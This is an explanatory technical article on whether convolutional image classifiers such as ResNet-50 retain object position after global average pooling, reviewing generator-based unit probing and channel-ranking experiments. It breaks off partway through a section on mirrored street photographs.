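# Location-tuned units in convolutional image classifiers: how they are identified and what positional information they encode

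## Why a convolutional classifier is expected to lose track of position

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for every name on a fixed list, such as "pug" or "airliner". Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) are a long-established family of these classifiers. Their designers wanted a dog to get the same answer in the left corner of a picture as in the right, so they chose an architecture that should discard position as it processes the image. This aim goes back to the neocognitron, a network that Kunihiko Fukushima described in the 1980s. According to *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018), Fukushima held that shifting a pattern did not change the network's final response.

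Researchers have nonetheless reported that some numbers computed near the output of trained CNNs seem to rise and fall with the object's position in the frame. Such a number is called a location-tuned unit, and changes in its value correspond to a consistent translation of the object, meaning a shift sideways or up and down. These units are puzzling because there is a short argument that they should not exist.

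### From a photograph to 2,048 numbers

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, the filter, over this grid. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the operation as

f_k(i, j) = max(w_k · x(i, j), 0)

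where x(i, j) is the patch of the input centred on position (i, j), w_k holds the weights of filter k, and the maximum replaces negative results by zero. One filter's output, computed at every position, is a channel, and the grid of values that the channel takes for a given picture is its feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance which pattern a filter responds to, but each filter uses the same weights at every position.

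One example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million training photographs. The network takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, and its first layer moves 64 filters across the crop two pixels at a time. This step size, called the stride, makes the output grid half as wide and half as high as the crop. A max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, halves the width and height again. Four groups of convolutional layers follow, and three of them begin with another halving.

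| Stage of ResNet-50 | Cells per side | Channels | Pixels between neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input crop | 224 | 3 (colours) | 1 |
| First convolution | 112 | 64 | 2 |
| Max pooling and first group | 56 | 256 | 4 |
| Second group | 28 | 512 | 8 |
| Third group | 14 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Fourth group | 7 | 2,048 | 32 |
| Global average pooling | 1 | 2,048 | none |

After the fourth group the dog has become 2,048 feature maps of 49 cells each. Global average pooling then replaces every map by its mean. With z_c(p) for the value of channel c at cell p, and H and W for the height and width of the map (both 7 here),

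r_c = (1/HW) Σ_p z_c(p)

This step reduces 100,352 numbers to 2,048. Lin and colleagues, who proposed it, valued it mainly as a guard against overfitting, but they also remarked that it "sums out the spatial information". The 2,048 means form the penultimate layer. Each one is a unit, and the whole list is the representation vector r. A linear classifier finishes the job: the score of class k is a weighted sum of the units,

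S_k = Σ_c w_kc r_c + b_k

with b_k a constant, and a last function (the softmax) turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities.

The dog's location is easy to read from the feature maps before pooling. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) uses the fact that the sums over channels and cells can be taken in either order. Weighting the feature maps by w_kc and adding them before averaging gives a map of which cells contributed to class k. Boxes drawn from such maps had a 37.1% error rate on a benchmark for locating objects, close to the 34.2% of a network trained with the objects' locations. The dispute is therefore about what positional information remains in r after averaging, not about the feature maps.

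Researchers began studying single units because some of them correspond to things people have names for. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a channel that fired on airplanes in a network trained to recognise scenes, although the training labels did not include airplanes. A simple threshold on that channel separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) examined all 2,048 units in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 one at a time.

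### The argument that pooling removes position

A layer is equivariant to translation if shifting its input shifts its output by the corresponding amount, and invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) gives a one-dimensional example in which the filter [1, 0, 1] turns the "image" [0,0,0,0,1,2,0,0,0,0] into [0,0,1,2,1,2,0,0]. Shifting the input one place to the right also shifts the output one place, to [0,0,0,1,2,1,2,0]. The convolution is therefore equivariant to this shift, while the mean of its output, 0.75 in both cases, is invariant to it.

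For the general case, let the image wrap around, so that whatever leaves on one side returns on the other, and let every filter move one cell at a time. Write x(p) for the input at cell p and w for the filter. The convolution is

(x ⋆ w)(p) = Σ_q x(q) w(q − p)

Now shift the input by t, which replaces x(q) by x(q − t). Substituting q′ = q − t gives

Σ_q x(q − t) w(q − p) = Σ_q′ x(q′) w(q′ − (p − t)) = (x ⋆ w)(p − t)

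which is the old output, shifted by t. Bulusu, Favoni and colleagues (2021) set out this derivation in *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks*, for simulations in physics whose grids really do wrap around. Replacing negative values by zero happens cell by cell and does not disturb the result. A stack of equivariant layers is therefore equivariant too, and in the last feature maps z_c(p) simply becomes z_c(p − t). Pooling then yields

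(1/HW) Σ_p z_c(p − t) = (1/HW) Σ_p z_c(p) = r_c

On a grid that wraps around, subtracting t from every cell's address only reorders the cells, so the sum and maximum of their values stay the same. A toy network in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) used global max pooling to tell plus signs from circles. It was trained on images with the shapes near the centre, but it still classified every test shape correctly when the shapes were in the corners.

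The proof does not depend on the weights, so it applies to untrained networks as well as trained ones. It also applies to all 2,048 units together. If no r_c changes when the picture shifts, then nothing computed from r changes either, including any weighted sum of the units. If a real classifier's units do carry some trace of the shift, at least one of the proof's premises must be false for that classifier.

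### Where real networks depart from the ideal

Strides are the best-documented departure from equivariance. Mouton and colleagues repeat their example with a stride of 2, which keeps every other output value. The original input gives [0,1,1,0], the input shifted by one gives [0,0,2,2], and the input shifted by two gives [0,0,1,1]. The means of these outputs are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Equivariance is guaranteed only for shifts that are multiples of the stride. ResNet-50 halves its grid five times, so the shifts must be multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, which is one shift in 1,024.

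Azulay and Weiss shrank photographs, placed them on a black canvas and moved them by one pixel. The shift changed the top answer of two published versions of ResNet-50 in 20% and 29% of cases. With ordinary crops, the figures were 6% and 14%.

If strides were the only cause of this sensitivity, a shift of 32 pixels would return every unit to its starting value, and the pattern would repeat seven times across the frame. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports this sort of banding in variants of VGG, an older CNN design, with accuracy peaking where the shift matches the pooling stride and dipping in between. Strides can make a unit's activation fluctuate as the dog moves, but they cannot on their own make it rise steadily from the left edge to the right.

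Borders could preserve information about position, because real photographs do not wrap around and the zeros that pad their edges affect only some cells. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) removed both this effect and the one caused by a fixed stride. They made the padding wrap around and chose which cells to keep by their content, so that a shifted picture keeps the same ones. ResNet classifiers with both changes gave the same answer for every wrapped shift of a test picture, even before training. This is good evidence that the proof of shift invariance describes the architecture correctly when its premises hold.

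Some departures from the proven result come from the picture itself and would occur even in a repaired network. When the dog slides partly out of the frame and its tail is cut off, a unit that responds to tails will respond less because the tail is missing, which is only indirectly an effect of position. Training includes many such pictures, because He and colleagues cut their crops at random from larger photographs. The proof also assumes that the whole picture moves. A dog that crosses a fixed lawn covers some patches of grass and uncovers others, so the result is not a shifted copy of the original. Moving the dog is equivalent to moving the whole picture only when the background is uniform.

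Training can make a classifier less sensitive to position, to some degree. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) tested a range of designs and found that only DenseNet-121 was invariant by architecture, but that all of them could learn to be, for instance by training on ImageNet first. But training acts on the class scores. The final classifier of ResNet-50 maps 2,048 numbers to 1,000, so r can vary in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. A classifier could therefore give the same scores wherever the dog appears and still encode the dog's coordinates in its penultimate layer. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, call the loss of position after pooling a common assumption and dispute it.

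### What tuning means

Neurophysiologists, from whom the word comes, use "tuning" for a measured relation. An experimenter who records from a cell in the visual cortex shows bars at a series of angles, notes the firing rate for each, and plots the rate against the angle. The plot is the tuning curve. A careful experimenter then repeats the series with bars of other lengths, contrasts and positions, because the cell may have responded to something that merely accompanied the angle the first time. For a classifier, let s be the property of interest, say the dog's horizontal coordinate, and let v stand for everything else about the picture. The tuning curve of unit c is

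R_c(s) = average over v of r_c(s, v)

The unit is tuned to s if this curve rises or falls with s and keeps roughly the same shape across breeds, sizes and backgrounds.

Papers on neural networks use "tuning" more loosely. Wehrheim and colleagues "tune" a unit by changing its activation themselves and having an image generator produce the matching image. This reverses the procedure for a tuning curve, which records how a unit responds to given images, so agreement between the two needs to be checked. Azulay and Weiss use the "spatial tuning" of a part detector to mean how quickly the response in one cell of a feature map fades as the part moves off-centre. A channel can be sharply tuned in this sense and still lose all of that tuning when its responses are averaged across the feature map.

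### Four things that go by the name of position or orientation

The object's place in the frame is the simplest of the four and is given by the coordinates of the dog's centre, measured from the edges of the picture. In-plane rotation is the angle through which the dog turns within the picture, as when the photographer tilts the camera. Viewpoint is the side from which the dog is photographed. A head-on photograph shows surfaces that a profile photograph lacks, so shifting or rotating the pixels of one cannot produce the other. A single part can also change its angle while the rest of the dog stays still, as when an ear pricks up.

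The pooling argument applies only to an object's position in the frame. A filter that responds to horizontal edges responds less once the edges tilt, and averaging over cells does not undo that. As *End-to-end analysis using image classification* (2022) notes, rotation, scale and the relative positions of objects can still matter in a network that is equivariant to shifts throughout. The argument therefore does not rule out units that track the direction the dog is viewed from or the angle of its ear, but a unit that tracks the dog's horizontal position needs a special explanation.

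Measurements do not always preserve these distinctions. Wehrheim and colleagues compare the pictures from before and after a change to a unit, and fit a single transformation (shift, rotation, scaling) to the whole picture. For parts, they fit an ellipse to the ear or the leg and record its angle. But if the whole dog rotates, the ellipse around its ear rotates too, so an experimenter cannot tell from the ear's angle alone whether the whole dog rotated or only the ear.

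There are three accounts of the positional information that survives in real classifiers. In the single-unit account, particular units each carry a readable signal of the object's position. In the distributed account, many units carry the signal jointly, and a weighted sum of their activity can recover the coordinates even if no single unit shows them clearly. In the by-product account, the signal is a side effect of image borders and of regularities in the training photographs. These accounts are compatible, because the by-product account concerns where the signal comes from and the other two concern how the units carry it. For example, zeros at the edge of the picture could produce a signal that a handful of units carry strongly and several hundred carry faintly.

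## Finding location-tuned units by changing a unit and watching the generated image move

Unit 278 of ResNet-50 provides some evidence for the single-unit account. In the *Supplementary Material* to *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube raised this unit's activation step by step and measured how the generated images moved. Across several starting images, they found "a clear preference towards a translation to the lower right". Units 300 and 1312 showed no overall shift or rotation. They use the term "location-tuned units" in the caption to their plot of these results.

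Wehrheim and colleagues describe the finding in three sentences of the supplement, because they designed the experiment to learn what each of the 2,048 units contributes to an animal's appearance, such as longer ears or a different coat. Shifts of the whole picture interfered with this, so they measured the shifts to remove them.

### From a unit to a picture

A researcher can easily double one number in the representation vector r, but the result is a list of 2,048 numbers, not a viewable image. To turn such a list back into a picture, Wehrheim and colleagues used an existing image generator, *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022). It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make pictures by competing against a second network trained to distinguish them from photographs. Like ResNet-50, it was trained on ImageNet. The generator produces each picture from a latent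 code w, which it computes from a random vector and a code for the class. StyleGAN-XL covers all ImageNet classes with one space of latent codes, whereas earlier GANs mostly covered a single category, such as faces.

To connect the two networks, Wehrheim and colleagues generated pictures from known latent codes, fed them to ResNet-50 and recorded r for each one. They collected 5,000 pictures per class, all of which ResNet-50 classified correctly, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the latent code from the representation vector:

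w̃ = M r + b

The linking network is a linear regression that predicts w from r as Mr + b. The matrix M has one column for each unit and one row for each number in w, and b is a constant vector. Least squares chooses M and b to minimize the sum of squared errors, Σ_i ‖w_i − M r_i − b‖². There are 25,000 pairs of w and r for the five dog breeds studied most closely (Chihuahua, pug, Weimaraner, Schnauzer and Border Collie).

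Examining a unit then takes four steps:

1. Generate a picture and record its representation vector r.
2. Replace one entry of r with a series of values, running from the lowest to the highest activation observed for that unit, and leave the other 2,047 entries alone.
3. Send each altered vector through the regression to get a latent code.
4. Have StyleGAN-XL draw a picture from each code.

The outcome is a short sequence of pictures in which, ideally, only the property that the unit stands for changes.

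The sequence is informative only if an unaltered r leads back to roughly the picture it came from. On newly generated test pictures, the squared error between w and w̃ was close to zero and significantly smaller than for randomly selected pictures. MoCov2, a perceptual distance that compares pictures by the features another network extracts from them, gave a consistent result. In the supplement, Wehrheim and colleagues ran 1,000 new latent codes through the whole loop and added two more measures, the pixel-by-pixel difference and a second perceptual distance. They also replaced the regression with two small neural networks, which did about equally well. The results were similar for three other classifiers, although for one, DenseNet-201, the neural networks worked better than the regression.

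These checks support the method in general, but they are weak evidence that it preserves position. The error in w averages over every number in the latent code, so a regression could recover breed, colour and pose, misplace the dog and still have a low error. The MoCov2 comparison adds little, because its features come from a network trained to represent different crops of one photograph similarly. The pixel-by-pixel difference is sensitive to shifts, but also to every other change in the image. A direct check would compare the dog's coordinates before and after the loop. If r held no positional information, the regression could only predict a typical position, and the reconstructed dogs would cluster there regardless of where the originals stood.

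The same reservation applies to the argument for using a linear link. Wehrheim and colleagues sampled 100 pictures from each of five random classes and found that they clustered by class in both w and r. Pictures that were similar in one space also tended to be similar in the other. Both results could hold even if the two spaces represented the object's identity similarly but its position differently.

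### Why a unit pushes every latent code in the same direction

The linear regression has a consequence that affects how to read the result for unit 278. Let e_j be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else, so that raising unit j by δ turns r into r + δe_j. The new latent code is

M(r + δe_j) + b = (Mr + b) + δMe_j = w̃ + δm_j

where m_j is column j of M. The change in the latent code is δm_j, and r has dropped out of it. Raising unit 278 by a given amount therefore adds the same vector to the code of a pug on a sofa as to that of a Border Collie in a field.

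Suppose there are three units and two latent numbers, and the rows of M are (0.5, 0, −1) and (0.2, 2, 0). Raising the second unit by 0.3 adds (0, 0.6) to the latent code, whether r is (1, 1, 1), (4, 0, 7) or the responses to any other picture. Sweeping a unit across its whole range therefore moves the latent code along a straight line with the same length and direction for every picture, and only the starting point differs.

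A unit counts as tuned only if its effect is consistent across pictures, but part of that consistency comes from the method itself. If changing unit 278 moves the dog to the lower right in twenty pictures, these are not twenty independent observations of ResNet-50, because the classifier contributes the same column of M to all of them. They do test whether StyleGAN-XL responds to that column in the same way from different starting points.

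Changing a unit does not always have the same effect on the generated image. Wehrheim and colleagues applied their pipeline to four kinds of fungus and found a unit that changed the size of the cap in three of them. In the fourth, the stinkhorn, it changed the cap's colour more than its size. So a consistent shift across starting pictures is a real result, but mainly about a direction in the generator's latent space.

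The strength of the effect depends on the length of the path through latent space, which is the unit's range multiplied by the length of its column. If two units have equally long columns, the one with the wider range can change the picture more. Because least squares estimates all the columns together, m_j reflects what unit j adds to the prediction when the other 2,047 units stay fixed. In ordinary pictures many units rise and fall together, so that contribution can differ from how unit j behaves when a dog moves.

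None of this holds for the two small neural networks. Each has a hidden layer that replaces negative values with zero, so the effect of raising a unit depends on which hidden values are above zero for a given picture, and the direction in latent space can vary from picture to picture. Since these networks reconstructed pictures about as well as the regression did, running unit 278 through them would be an easy way to test whether the shift it produces depends on using a linear link.

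### How PUMP finds matching points

With 2,048 units and many starting pictures, there are too many sequences to judge by eye, so Wehrheim and colleagues automated the comparison with an image-matching method. *PUMP* (Revaud, Leroy and colleagues, 2022) aims to match corresponding points between two pictures of the same scene.

Their network computes a descriptor for every pixel, a list of 128 numbers that summarises the pixel's surroundings. The similarity C(p, q) between pixel p in one picture and pixel q in the other is the product of their descriptors, multiplied entry by entry and added up. This alone is unreliable, because one patch of brown fur looks much like another. PUMP therefore assumes that neighbouring points in one picture match neighbouring points in the other, in roughly the same arrangement. It scores larger patches by averaging the scores of the four smaller patches inside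 them:

C¹(p, q) = ¼ Σ_v C⁰(p + v, q + v)

Here v runs over the four diagonal steps from the centre of the large patch to the centres of the small ones. The average is high only if all four small patches have good matches in the same layout. Before each round of averaging, PUMP keeps the best score in each small neighbourhood, which tolerates slight deformations. After each round, it raises the scores to the power 1.5 to strengthen good matches relative to weak ones. The patches double in width with every round until they are about as large as the picture.

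The matching also assumes that a point in one picture corresponds to at most one point in the other. During training, Revaud and colleagues penalised the network when a large patch matched several places. When they match two finished pictures, they find one match for each 4-by-4-pixel patch and discard matches that fail when the search is run in the opposite direction. A 256-by-256-pixel picture can therefore supply up to 4,096 matches.

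On HPatches, a benchmark of scenes pictured from different viewpoints, about three quarters of the matches fell within one pixel of the right place and 97% within five. A shift of ten pixels should therefore be easy to detect in a picture with enough texture. Revaud and colleagues warn that the method can fail on untextured areas and repeating patterns, which in dog pictures could mean a plain wall or a tiled floor. Their training pictures were also mostly of famous landmarks, which don't move as dogs do.

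Large rotations could also produce poor matches, because the matching code that Revaud and colleagues released does not allow for rotation unless the user specifies how many degrees to tolerate. Wehrheim and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing neighbouring pictures in a sequence, between which the rotation should be small.

### From matching points to a single movement

The next step condenses thousands of matches into one overall movement. An affine map sends each point x of one picture to a point

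x′ = Ax + t

in the other, where A is a 2-by-2 matrix and t is a pair of numbers. These six numbers can describe a shift, a rotation, a change of size or a slant of the whole picture, but not an ear that pricks up while the head stays still. The standard way to find them is least squares again, which minimises Σ_i ‖x′_i − Ax_i − t‖² over all the matches.

Wehrheim and colleagues introduced the affine map to remove global changes. They use it to align the altered image with the original, then run PUMP again. Any remaining movement is local, and they draw it as a field of small arrows. For a longer sequence, they start at the end, align the last image with the one before it, align both with the one before that, and continue back to the first image. They extract translation and rotation from the map itself only in the supplement.

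A single map for the whole picture does not distinguish the dog from its background. If the dog moves ten pixels to the right across a motionless lawn and supplies 40% of the matches, a least-squares fit moves the average matched point by four pixels. If the lawn moves with the dog, as when the photographer turns the camera, the fit gives ten. Some fitting methods discard matches that disagree with the majority, so they could keep only the lawn's matches and give zero. The translation of unit 278 is therefore a translation of the picture, whereas a location-tuned unit, by definition, corresponds to a translation of the object.

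Wehrheim and colleagues already had the means to measure the dog's position separately from changes in the lawn. For a different analysis, they trained a small network to label the pixels of generated pictures as ear, snout, leg, body and so on, using five hand-labelled pictures per class. They used the labels to measure each part's area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle. They could also have averaged the coordinates of all the pixels labelled as part of the dog to find its position in the frame.

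### Reading rotation and translation off the map

The rotation angle comes from A alone. If the picture turns by an angle θ and grows by a factor s, the entries of A are

a11 = a22 = s cos θ, a21 = s sin θ, a12 = −s sin θ

It follows that a21 − a12 = 2s sin θ and a11 + a22 = 2s cos θ, and therefore

θ = atan2(a21 − a12, a11 + a22)

The function atan2 returns the angle whose sine and cosine are in the same proportion as its two arguments. The factor s cancels, so a change of size does not affect the angle. If A also includes slant, the formula gives the rotation closest to A in the least-squares sense. In most image software, vertical position increases downwards, so a positive θ means a clockwise turn.

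Translation is harder to read, because t is not in general the distance that the picture moved. It is the place to which the map sends the point (0, 0), and so it gives the movement of that one point. Image software usually puts (0, 0) in the upper left corner. Any other point x moves by

d(x) = (A − I)x + t

where I is the matrix that leaves every point in place. The movement is the same everywhere only if A = I, which means that the picture neither turns nor changes size.

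In an invented example, a picture is 256 pixels wide and high, A = 1.1·I and t = (−2.8, −2.8), with coordinates measured from the upper left corner. The picture's centre, at (128, 128), lands at 1.1 × 128 − 2.8 = 138 in both coordinates, so it moves ten pixels to the right and ten pixels down, although t alone suggests a slight move towards the upper left. The table includes this case and some others, all measured from the same corner.

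| Change in the picture | A | t | Movement of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 10 pixels right and 10 down | I | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
| The same shift, with 10% enlargement | 1.1·I | (−2.8, −2.8) | (10, 10) |
| 10% enlargement about the centre | 1.1·I | (−12.8, −12.8) | (0, 0) |
| 10% shrinkage about the centre | 0.9·I | (12.8, 12.8) | (0, 0) |
| Clockwise turn of 10° about the centre | rotation by 10° | (24.2, −20.3) | (0, 0) |

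Shrinkage matters most for unit 278, for which Wehrheim and colleagues report movement to the lower right. If they measured t from the upper left corner, a picture that shrinks towards its centre without moving would also have a t that points to the lower right, so a unit that makes the dog smaller would look like a unit that moves it. If they measured the movement at the centre of the picture, this explanation fails. Their description of the analysis does not specify the origin, so anyone who wants to build on the result would need to check the code they released.

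The sign of the movement also needs checking. A map from the original picture to the altered one describes how the picture moved, but aligning the altered picture with the original requires the reverse map, x = A⁻¹(x′ − t). NAVER (2022), the company behind PUMP, published a demonstration script that does this kind of alignment by deforming the second picture to fit the first. For a plain shift, the reverse map's translation term has the opposite sign. In the example with 10% enlargement, the reverse map's translation term is (2.5, 2.5), although the map moves the centre about nine pixels to the upper left.

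If the reported translation came from the alignment, "lower right" would mean that the dog moves to the upper left as the activation of unit 278 increases. The unit could still count as location-tuned, because the shift would be just as consistent. But a researcher who moved a real dog across the frame to confirm the result would look for the opposite trend.

### One unit out of 2,048

Even if the direction is right and the movement is a true translation, it is hard to tell how unusual unit 278 is. Wehrheim and colleagues write that "some units" are tuned to global changes, but they don't give a count, set a threshold for which units qualify, or report a significance test. Unit 278 is the only example they name, and they name none for rotation of the whole picture. They do rank units by how much each one changes the angle of the snout, the nose or the ears.

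Searching the layer for the unit that shifts the image most strongly to the lower right would turn up a striking example even if positional information were spread across the whole layer rather than concentrated in a distinct group of location-tuned units. Among 2,048 values drawn from a normal distribution, the largest is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean.

Wehrheim and colleagues plotted how much each unit changes the area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle of individual body parts. In every case the distribution over units was continuous and roughly normal. They infer that single units may not strongly encode particular features, and that several units may represent a feature together. If translation follows the same pattern, unit 278 is at the far end of a continuum, and the number of location-tuned units depends on the chosen threshold. This would favour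 the distributed account, but units at the extreme could still carry a usable signal by themselves.

Some parts do seem to depend on fewer units than others. To quantify this, Wehrheim and colleagues list the change that each unit causes in a given feature and compute the sparsity of the list x:

s(x) = (√k − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1)

Here k is the number of entries, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The sparsity is 1 if a single unit causes all the change and 0 if every unit causes the same amount. For 2,048 values from a normal distribution centred on zero, the sparsity is about 0.21. When sparsity was averaged over 100 starting pictures, features of the tongue were sparse, while those of the head were more distributed. Applying the formula to the movement of the picture's centre would show whether position is more like the tongue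 features or the head features.

A significance test would need a better baseline than zero movement. Testing each unit against zero at the usual 5% level would pass about 102 of the 2,048 units by chance. Correcting for the number of tests would not fully solve the problem, because each unit pushes the latent code in a fixed direction, and almost any direction will move the picture a little. With enough starting pictures, even a half-pixel shift would be significant. A more informative test would push the latent code in random directions, by the same distance as unit 278 does, and count how often the picture moves as far as it does with unit 278.

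Wehrheim and colleagues acknowledge that the method so far works only with generated pictures, because generators do not yet capture the full variety of real photographs. They also assume that classifiers encode many of the features a GAN can generate. They add that the method does not carry over to vision transformers, because these cut the picture into patches and encode information by region, while the latent space of StyleGAN-XL is not organised by region.

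Wehrheim and colleagues also concentrated on classes that resemble each other, such as breeds of dog, so that fine differences would stand out. They expect the regression to emphasise large-scale features when the classes are more varied. A shift of the whole image is a large-scale feature, so the choice of classes may affect which units appear to be location-tuned. They have already fitted regressions for fungi and for birds, and could use them to test whether unit 278 also moves a toucan to the lower right.

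## Finding position channels by moving the input

Part of unit 278's apparent effect comes from an image generator. Islam and colleagues, who used no generator, moved or mirrored the input, recorded which pooled values changed, and then switched off the channels that changed most. They conclude that positional information survives global average pooling and that particular channels carry it. Their work is the best evidence for that view, although some experiments support it much better than others.

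### Naming a cell on a black grid

In the first experiment, Islam and colleagues placed one photograph in one cell of a grid, left every other cell black, and trained a network to identify the cell. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. A 3×3 grid has nine possible answers and a 7×7 grid has 49.

GAPNet, the first of two networks built from ResNet-18 (a shallower relative of ResNet-50), has no linear classifier after pooling. Its last convolutional layer has one channel for each cell of the grid, and the mean of channel k is the score for cell k. The network is therefore correct only if channel k has the highest mean when the photograph is in cell k. This would be impossible on a grid that wraps around, because moving the photograph would not change the means.

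The second network, PermuteNet, keeps the linear classifier but randomly shuffles the pooled values before they reach it. Islam and colleagues also trained versions of both networks to identify the object instead of the cell. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when the networks pad their feature maps with zeros.

| Grid | Chance, cell | GAPNet, cell | PermuteNet, cell | GAPNet, object | PermuteNet, object |
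|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 11 | 100 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| 5×5 | 4 | 100 | 37.8 | 82.4 | 72.2 |
| 7×7 | 2 | 100 | 21.4 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

GAPNet's perfect scores refute the general claim that pooling removes position. Strides probably don't explain the scores, because if neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, every move between cells is a multiple of ResNet-18's total stride, and strides alone would leave the means unchanged. The remaining candidate is the borders, which Islam, Jia and Bruce had already identified as a source of positional information. GAPNet also scored 100% with two other kinds of padding, but *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) showed that a black background had confounded a similar comparison of padding types.

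### What it means to encode position in the order of the channels

Islam and colleagues infer from PermuteNet's losses that CNNs encode position in the ordering of the channels, and that object identity depends much less on that ordering. The wording is a little misleading, because channels have no natural order. Renumbering them all would not change the output if the classifier's weights were renumbered to match. The claim is that a readout can recover position only if each channel always feeds the same one of its inputs.

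Suppose a grid has three cells and the network has three channels. A photograph in the left cell produces the pooled values (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), one in the middle cell produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), and one in the right cell produces (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Which channel has the largest value identifies the cell. After a random shuffle of the values, each cell still has one large value and two small ones, but their order no longer identifies the cell.

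If the shuffle were the same every time, the linear classifier could simply learn its weights in the new order. PermuteNet's shuffle must therefore vary, and yet the network still named the right cell in 78.8% of cases on the smallest grid. Averaging over all possible orders shows how. The average score of cell k is

w̄_k u + b_k, with u = Σ_c r_c

where w̄_k is the mean of the weights for cell k and u is the total activation. Differences between the weights of individual channels contribute only noise, so the best that PermuteNet can do is to read the total.

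A single total can still distinguish many cells. If the earlier layers make u close to 1 for cell 1, close to 2 for cell 2 and so on, the score for cell k, 2ku − k², is highest for the cell whose number is closest to u. Nine levels of total activation are easier to keep apart than 49, which would explain why PermuteNet's accuracy falls as the grid grows. However, its accuracy rises relative to chance, from about seven times the chance rate on the 3×3 grid to about ten times on the 7×7 grid.

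The number of cells rises from nine to 49 across the experiment while the number of object classes stays at ten, which weakens the contrast between position and identity. On the 3×3 grid, where the two tasks have almost the same number of possible answers, PermuteNet was more accurate on cells (78.8%) than on objects (73.6%). It did trail GAPNet by more on cells (21.2 percentage points) than on objects (9.0), which gives the contrast some support. But Islam and colleagues also trained for 20 passes through the data on the location task and 100 on the object task, with a learning rate ten times as high for objects.

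The result does not extend to ordinary classifiers, which cannot recognise objects from shuffled units. In a trained ResNet-50, the weight for "pug" on unit 12 is useful only when it multiplies unit 12's output, so shuffling the 2,048 units would ruin both the class scores and any readout of position. PermuteNet could classify objects because training had adapted its earlier layers to the shuffling.

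### From what pooling can carry to what classifiers keep

Islam and colleagues trained GAPNet to report location, so its accuracy shows what positional information can pass through global average pooling, but not what remains in a network trained to classify objects. GAPNet's assignment of one channel to each cell is not evidence for the single-unit account either, because the network's design requires it.

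Training on objects should work against positional information, since a classifier has to give the same answer wherever the object appears. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* includes a measure of this effect in the penultimate layer. Let T be the average cosine similarity between a network's activations for the same object in two places, and U the average similarity for two different objects. The invariance score is

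I = (T − U)/(1 − U)

The score equals 1 if moving an object does not change the direction of the activation vector, and 0 if moving it changes the vector as much as replacing it with another object. For untrained networks, including ResNet-50, the score was almost always below 0.2. After training on objects that appeared all over the canvas, it averaged 0.83 on kinds of objects the networks had not seen.

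Activations with a score of 0.83 can still encode position. If U were 0.5, T would be about 0.92, which means that moving the object turns the activation vector by about 24 degrees. A linear readout could use this change to recover position if the vector turns in a similar direction for every object. This would be much harder if the direction varied from object to object, even though the invariance score would be the same.

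Islam and colleagues tested for such a readout in their supplement. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, froze its weights, and presented the same black grids. They trained only a new last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the channels at every cell of the feature map and then averages the result. As with the maps of Zhou and colleagues, the two steps can be taken in either order:

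(1/HW) Σ_p (Σ_c v_kc z_c(p) + a_k) = Σ_c v_kc r_c + a_k

Here v_kc is the weight of channel c for grid cell k, and a_k is a constant. The right-hand side contains only pooled values, so this is linear decoding of position from r, even though the new layer comes before pooling in the network diagram.

In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) applies a pretrained classifier's own weights at each cell of the feature map to show which object is where, much as Zhou and colleagues did. The readout from the frozen ResNet-18 has no such map because pooling has already merged the cells.

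Islam and colleagues report that their readout recovered the photograph's location from the frozen classifier, and also from a ResNet-18 trained to label the pixels of photographs. As before, the readout failed when the channels were shuffled. They plot the accuracies for the three grid sizes but don't list the values. The result from the frozen classifier is more relevant to ordinary classifiers than GAPNet's 100% accuracy, because nobody trained the frozen classifier to report location.

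The black grid also removes two of the confounds found in real photographs, cropping at the edge of the frame and a changing background. But a small photograph surrounded by black differs from most ImageNet pictures, in which scenery usually continues to the edge. A signal that is easy to decode on a black canvas could be much weaker in a busy street scene. The decoder's success is also compatible with both the single-unit and the distributed account, because it may use a handful of ResNet-18's 512 pooled channels or all of them.

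### Ranking channels with mirrored photographs

To find individual position channels, Islam and colleagues used street photographs instead of black grids. The photographs came from Cityscapes, a collection of driving scenes from Germany. The network, DeepLabv3-ResNet-50, performs semantic segmentation, which means it labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The representation they examined has 2,048 channels, as many as the penultimate layer of ResNet-50.

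They mirrored each validation photograph left to right, ran both versions through the network and averaged every feature map. An object on the left of the original is on the right of the mirror image, so a channel that encodes horizontal position should change. With I_i for photograph i, Ī_i for its mirror image and N for the number of photographs, the position score of channel j is

P_j = (1/N) Σ_i |r_j(I_i) − r_j(Ī_i)|

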